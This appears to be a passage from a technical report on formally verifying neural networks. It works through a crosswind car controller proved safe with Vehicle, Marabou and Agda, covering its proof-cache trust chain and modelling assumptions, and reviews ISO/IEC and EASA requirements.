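Other results suggest that verifiers are often more limiting than specification languages. CAISAR could express properties of composed networks, but its back ends mostly timed out when checking them. In 2022, NeSAL could express global properties of image classifiers, but the experiments needed networks with about a hundred neurons. Marabou verified the crosswind controller, which has more than 20,000 neurons, in the same year. However, that network has only two inputs and a very simple task, while NSV, also built on Marabou,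 had to search every possible image.

A network's size therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a verifier can handle it. The 2026 competition included networks much larger than those of ACAS Xu. Ladner and colleagues list a benchmark based on VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, and α,β-CROWN's team entered every benchmark. But α,β-CROWN left many of the vision-transformer queries unsolved, even though they involved only small changes to known images. A requirement about every image that shows a pedestrian would be far harder to verify.

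A richer language can also make verification harder in principle, though it does not always do so. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) compares linear conditions with conditions on the individual binary digits of numbers. For networks with fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point, the problem is NP-complete with linear conditions. It becomes PSPACE-complete with conditions on binary digits, which most researchers believe is harder. For floating-point networks, the problem is NP-complete with either kind of condition.

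Deciding what to require may be the hardest part. The English version of NeSAL's second property requires the classifier to label realistic images correctly and with high confidence, but the formula requires only high confidence, so a classifier that confidently mislabels every image would satisfy it. Lumos has the same difficulty with right turns in heavy rain, where the program's "correct" answer is open to dispute.

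Writing the notation is becoming the easy part of specifying a requirement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote correct Lumos programs from English descriptions for all six specifications that Chaudhary and colleagues tried, although they first had to revise the descriptions up to three times.

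## How does a verified network property support a claim about a whole system?

The crosswind controller returns one number, a change in the car's sideways velocity, and a verifier can prove limits on that number. Showing that those limits are enough to keep the car on the road takes a further argument about the wind, the sensor and the program around the network. A VNN-LIB query cannot contain that argument because it covers only a fixed number of network runs.

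### Three lemmas

Cordeiro and colleagues divide the work into three lemmas. As before, f is the network, e converts real quantities into its inputs, and u converts its outputs back. A program s calls the combined function u ∘ f ∘ e, which applies e, then f, then u. Ξ is the property of the network alone, Φ is the property of the network with its conversions, and Ψ is the property of the whole program.

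| Lemma | In symbols | In words | Suitable tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Ξ(f) | The trained network has the network property | A verifier |
| Conversion | for all g, Ξ(g) implies Φ(u ∘ g ∘ e) | Any network with that property meets the requirement in real units once the conversions are added | A compiler such as Vehicle |
| Program | for all h, Φ(h) implies Ψ(s(h)) | Any function that meets the requirement in real units makes the program safe | A proof assistant |

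Substituting f for g and u ∘ f ∘ e for h gives Ψ(s(u ∘ f ∘ e)), the claim about the finished system.

The conversion and program lemmas hold for every suitable function, so they don't depend on the trained weights. A team that retrains its network has to re-prove only the network lemma, as long as the conversions and the program stay the same.

No single tool is good at all three. According to Daggitt and colleagues, the largest network verified entirely inside a proof assistant by 2025 had a few hundred neurons. Specialised verifiers had handled networks with up to millions of neurons, but they cannot reason about arbitrary program code. The conversion lemma suits neither kind of tool, which is an instance of the embedding gap.

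### The car, the wind and the road

The car example adapts a 1990 problem by Boyer, Green and Moore. A car drives along a straight road that extends 3 units either side of the centre, while a crosswind pushes it sideways. Let p be its distance from the centre, v its sideways velocity and w the wind speed. All three start at zero, and a prime marks the value after the next step:

w′ = w + change in wind  
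p′ = p + v + w′  
a0 = p′ + sensor error  
v′ = v + c(a0, a1)

Here a0 is the new sensor reading, a1 is the previous one, and c is the controller. The safety requirement is that if the wind never changes by more than 1 per step and the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25, the car never leaves the road.

A simple formula already does the job: c = a1 − 2·a0. With a perfect sensor, it steers the car to the exact centre of the road at the next step, apart from any new change in the wind. Suppose the wind strengthens by 1 at every step and the sensor errors are 0.25, −0.25 and 0.25:

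| Step | Wind | Position | Reading | Change in velocity | New velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −1.75 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.75 | 2 | −3.75 | −5.5 |

The formula never lets the car drift further than 1.75, because two sensor errors contribute at most 0.75 and the wind adds at most 1. That leaves 1.25 units of road to spare, so a network may differ from the formula by up to 1.25. This explains the odd-looking condition that Vehicle compiled into queries earlier. Whenever both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25,

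−1.25 < c + 2·a0 − a1 < 1.25.

### Why the condition is enough

Daggitt and colleagues prove the safety requirement in Agda by induction, showing that each step leaves the car in a state from which the next step is also safe. Let d = p + v + w, the position the car would reach next if the wind stayed the same. The property that must hold at every step is that d lies strictly between −2 and 2.

1. At the start d is 0, so the claim holds.
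2. The next position is d plus the change in wind, so it is less than 3 from the centre and the car is on the road.
3. The new reading is therefore within 3.25, as the previous one was, so the condition on the controller applies.
4. The new value of d is p′ + v′ + w′. Since v + w′ equals p′ − p, this simplifies to c + 2·p′ − p.
5. Replacing positions by readings changes this by at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75. The new d is therefore smaller in size than 1.25 + 0.75 = 2, and the claim holds again.

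The theorem in Agda reads:

```
finalState-onRoad : ∀ xs →
  All ValidObservation xs → OnRoad (finalState xs)
```

Here `xs` is a list of observations, each with a change in wind and a sensor error. The theorem states that if all of these changes and errors are within their limits, the car is on the road after the last observation. The list can have any length, so the theorem covers drives of any length.

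The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A network could match the formula for readings up to 2 and return nonsense beyond that. It would fail the condition, and a verifier would return sat, but the car would still stay on the road because its readings never exceed 2 under the formula. A counterexample to a network property is therefore a reason to examine the system, but does not by itself show that it is unsafe.

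### Verifying the controller

The 2022 version used a network with more than 20,000 nodes in three layers. Daggitt and colleagues chose Marabou because the condition mixes inputs and outputs in one inequality, which verifiers based on bound propagation could not accept at the time. Marabou answered both queries in about 20 seconds on a mid-range laptop.

That network took its readings unscaled, so the conversion lemma had nothing to do. The scaling described earlier came in with the 2025 version.

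Other tools analyse the network and its environment together. Verisig, for instance, has shown that a small vehicle with a learned controller never comes within 30 centimetres of a wall. In 2022 it could handle networks of only about 100 neurons, though it accepted smooth activation functions that Reluplex could not. The three-lemma approach can handle larger networks because the verifier does not have to analyse the environment, but someone has to find a suitable condition like the one above.

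### How the result reaches Agda

Vehicle exports the specification as an Agda file. These are the parts that matter for trust, slightly shortened:

```
postulate controller : InputVector → OutputVector

abstract
  safe : ∀ x → SafeInput x → SafeOutput x
  safe = checkVehicleProperty record
    { proofCache = "path/to/property/file.vclp" }
```

A `postulate` introduces something without defining it. Agda has the type of `controller`, which takes two numbers and returns one, but it does not have the network's weights and cannot run it. `safe` is the requirement in metres. The file calls `checkVehicleProperty` where an ordinary Agda file would give a proof. This macro uses Vehicle to check whether the property has been verified. Readers can see that the proof stops there and relies on an outside program, although Marabou's name does not appear in these lines.

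Vehicle looks up the verdict in a *proof cache*, a file that stores the queries, their results, and a hash (a short fingerprint of a file's contents) of every network and dataset involved. It recomputes each hash and returns the recorded verdict if they all match the stored ones. It does not rerun Marabou, because Agda users recheck their work several times a minute and could not wait 20 seconds each time.

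If someone retrains the network and overwrites the ONNX file, the hash changes and the Agda proof fails. The team then has to run the verifier on the new network. If it returns unsat on both queries, the old proof about the car works again without any edits. Even a harmless re-export can change the file and force a new run. The hash check covers only the file on the developer's disk, so someone still has to make sure that the same file goes into the car.

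In 2022, a careless or malicious user could edit the statement of `safe` in the generated file, for example by tightening the limits on the output, and Vehicle would not detect the change. Vehicle stored a hash of the generated code but could not find the edited file, because an Agda macro cannot determine which file called it.

Agda therefore checks the program lemma in full and relies on Vehicle for the other two together. Daggitt and colleagues say they have not formalised the correctness of the export to Agda. The export is not trivial, because a property is a true-or-false value in Vehicle but a type whose members are proofs in Agda. The team hopes to replace the hashes with proof certificates that Agda could check directly.

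In the 2022 paper, one intermediate form of the specification misprints the limits on a reading p0 as `3.25 <= p0 <= -3.25`, which no number satisfies. The final queries have the limits in the right order. If a compiler really made this mistake, the verifier would return unsat for any network, and Agda would accept the theorem.

### What the theorem assumes

The authors call the example a "toy scenario", which they chose partly because it fits in a paper. In 2022 they also said that the problem was hardly challenging for a neural network and that 20,000 nodes were "complete overkill". The formula a1 − 2·a0 supports their assessment, since it needs no network. The example is good evidence that the tools can be connected, but only weak evidence that the method would work for a real car.

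The result depends on several assumptions about the world. In the model, the car has no width, so p = 2.9 counts as on the road even though nearly half of a real car would be over the edge. For a car 1.8 metres wide, p would have to stay within 2.1, and the controller's margin would shrink from 1.25 to 0.35. The model also puts no limit on sideways velocity. If the wind strengthened by 1 per step for 50 steps, the car would need a sideways velocity of about −50 to cancel it, and in the model it can reach this instantly.

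The 0.25 limit on sensor error is perhaps the hardest to justify. If the position came from a camera and a second network, the limit would itself be a claim about a learned component. Daggitt and colleagues see their method as complementary to work that gives statistical guarantees for networks used as sensors. With such a guarantee, "never leaves the road" would become "leaves the road with at most a certain probability", and the Agda theorem would have to change too.

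The Agda model also uses exact fractions, while the car's computer would round. Proving the condition with 1.249 in place of 1.25 would cover rounding errors of up to 0.001 in the controller's output. The conversion e must also match the deployed one, which is easy for a single division but harder for a camera pipeline. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a study in which accounting for the whole image-recognition pipeline, including camera noise and image processing, made a 6% difference in accuracy.

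### What standards and regulators ask for

The most specific document is a standard on formal methods for neural-network robustness, ISO/IEC 24029-2, from the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2023). Standards of this kind are voluntary, and "shall" marks what a user must do to conform. Its clauses on the domain, which is the set of possible inputs, and on stability, meaning how far an output stays the same when the inputs change, include these requirements:

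- Clearly defined attributes, such as the minimum size of a face in an image, shall determine the domain.
- Anyone who wants to prove that a network still performs well on noisy inputs shall express a stability property.
- A criterion for that property shall define at least the domain, the output values and the stability expected. It applies to the whole domain, so passing on a test set is not enough.
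- Anyone who compares two networks shall use the same task, domain and objective.

Together, these clauses in effect require a P and a Q, but stated in terms of the environment. In one of the standard's examples, a photograph of a car should keep its label when rotated by up to 5 degrees, which is a requirement at the level of Φ. A VNN-LIB query must express it in terms of pixels, and the clauses do not prescribe a language for either version. The car's steering condition is also not a stability requirement, because it requires the output to change with the readings.

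The standard's definitions could be more exact. A note says that a more sensitive network is "less likely to change its outputs when input changes are informative", which contradicts the definition it explains. The glossary also defines "model checking" as "formal expression of a theory", which was the definition of "model" in the 2022 ISO/IEC draft.

A 2023 project by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace concluded that formal methods can help meet certification objectives on stability, robustness and intended behaviour. The team tried them on a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings. The estimates support maintenance on the ground, a much less critical use than steering an aircraft. In its report, the team deliberately recommended no particular tool and said that the tools need to scale better.

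EASA followed in November 2025 with NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. EASA's summary links the proposal to the EU's AI Act and does not mention formal methods or a specification language. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them, and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

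No known aviation or automotive rule requires VNN-LIB, Vehicle or any similar language. A manufacturer that submitted an unsat result as evidence would therefore have to use its own safety case to explain the query, the conversions and the link to the aircraft or car. Industrial precedents are also scarce. The one reported for CAISAR concerns AIMOS, a testing tool that CAISAR can call, so it involves tests instead of proofs.
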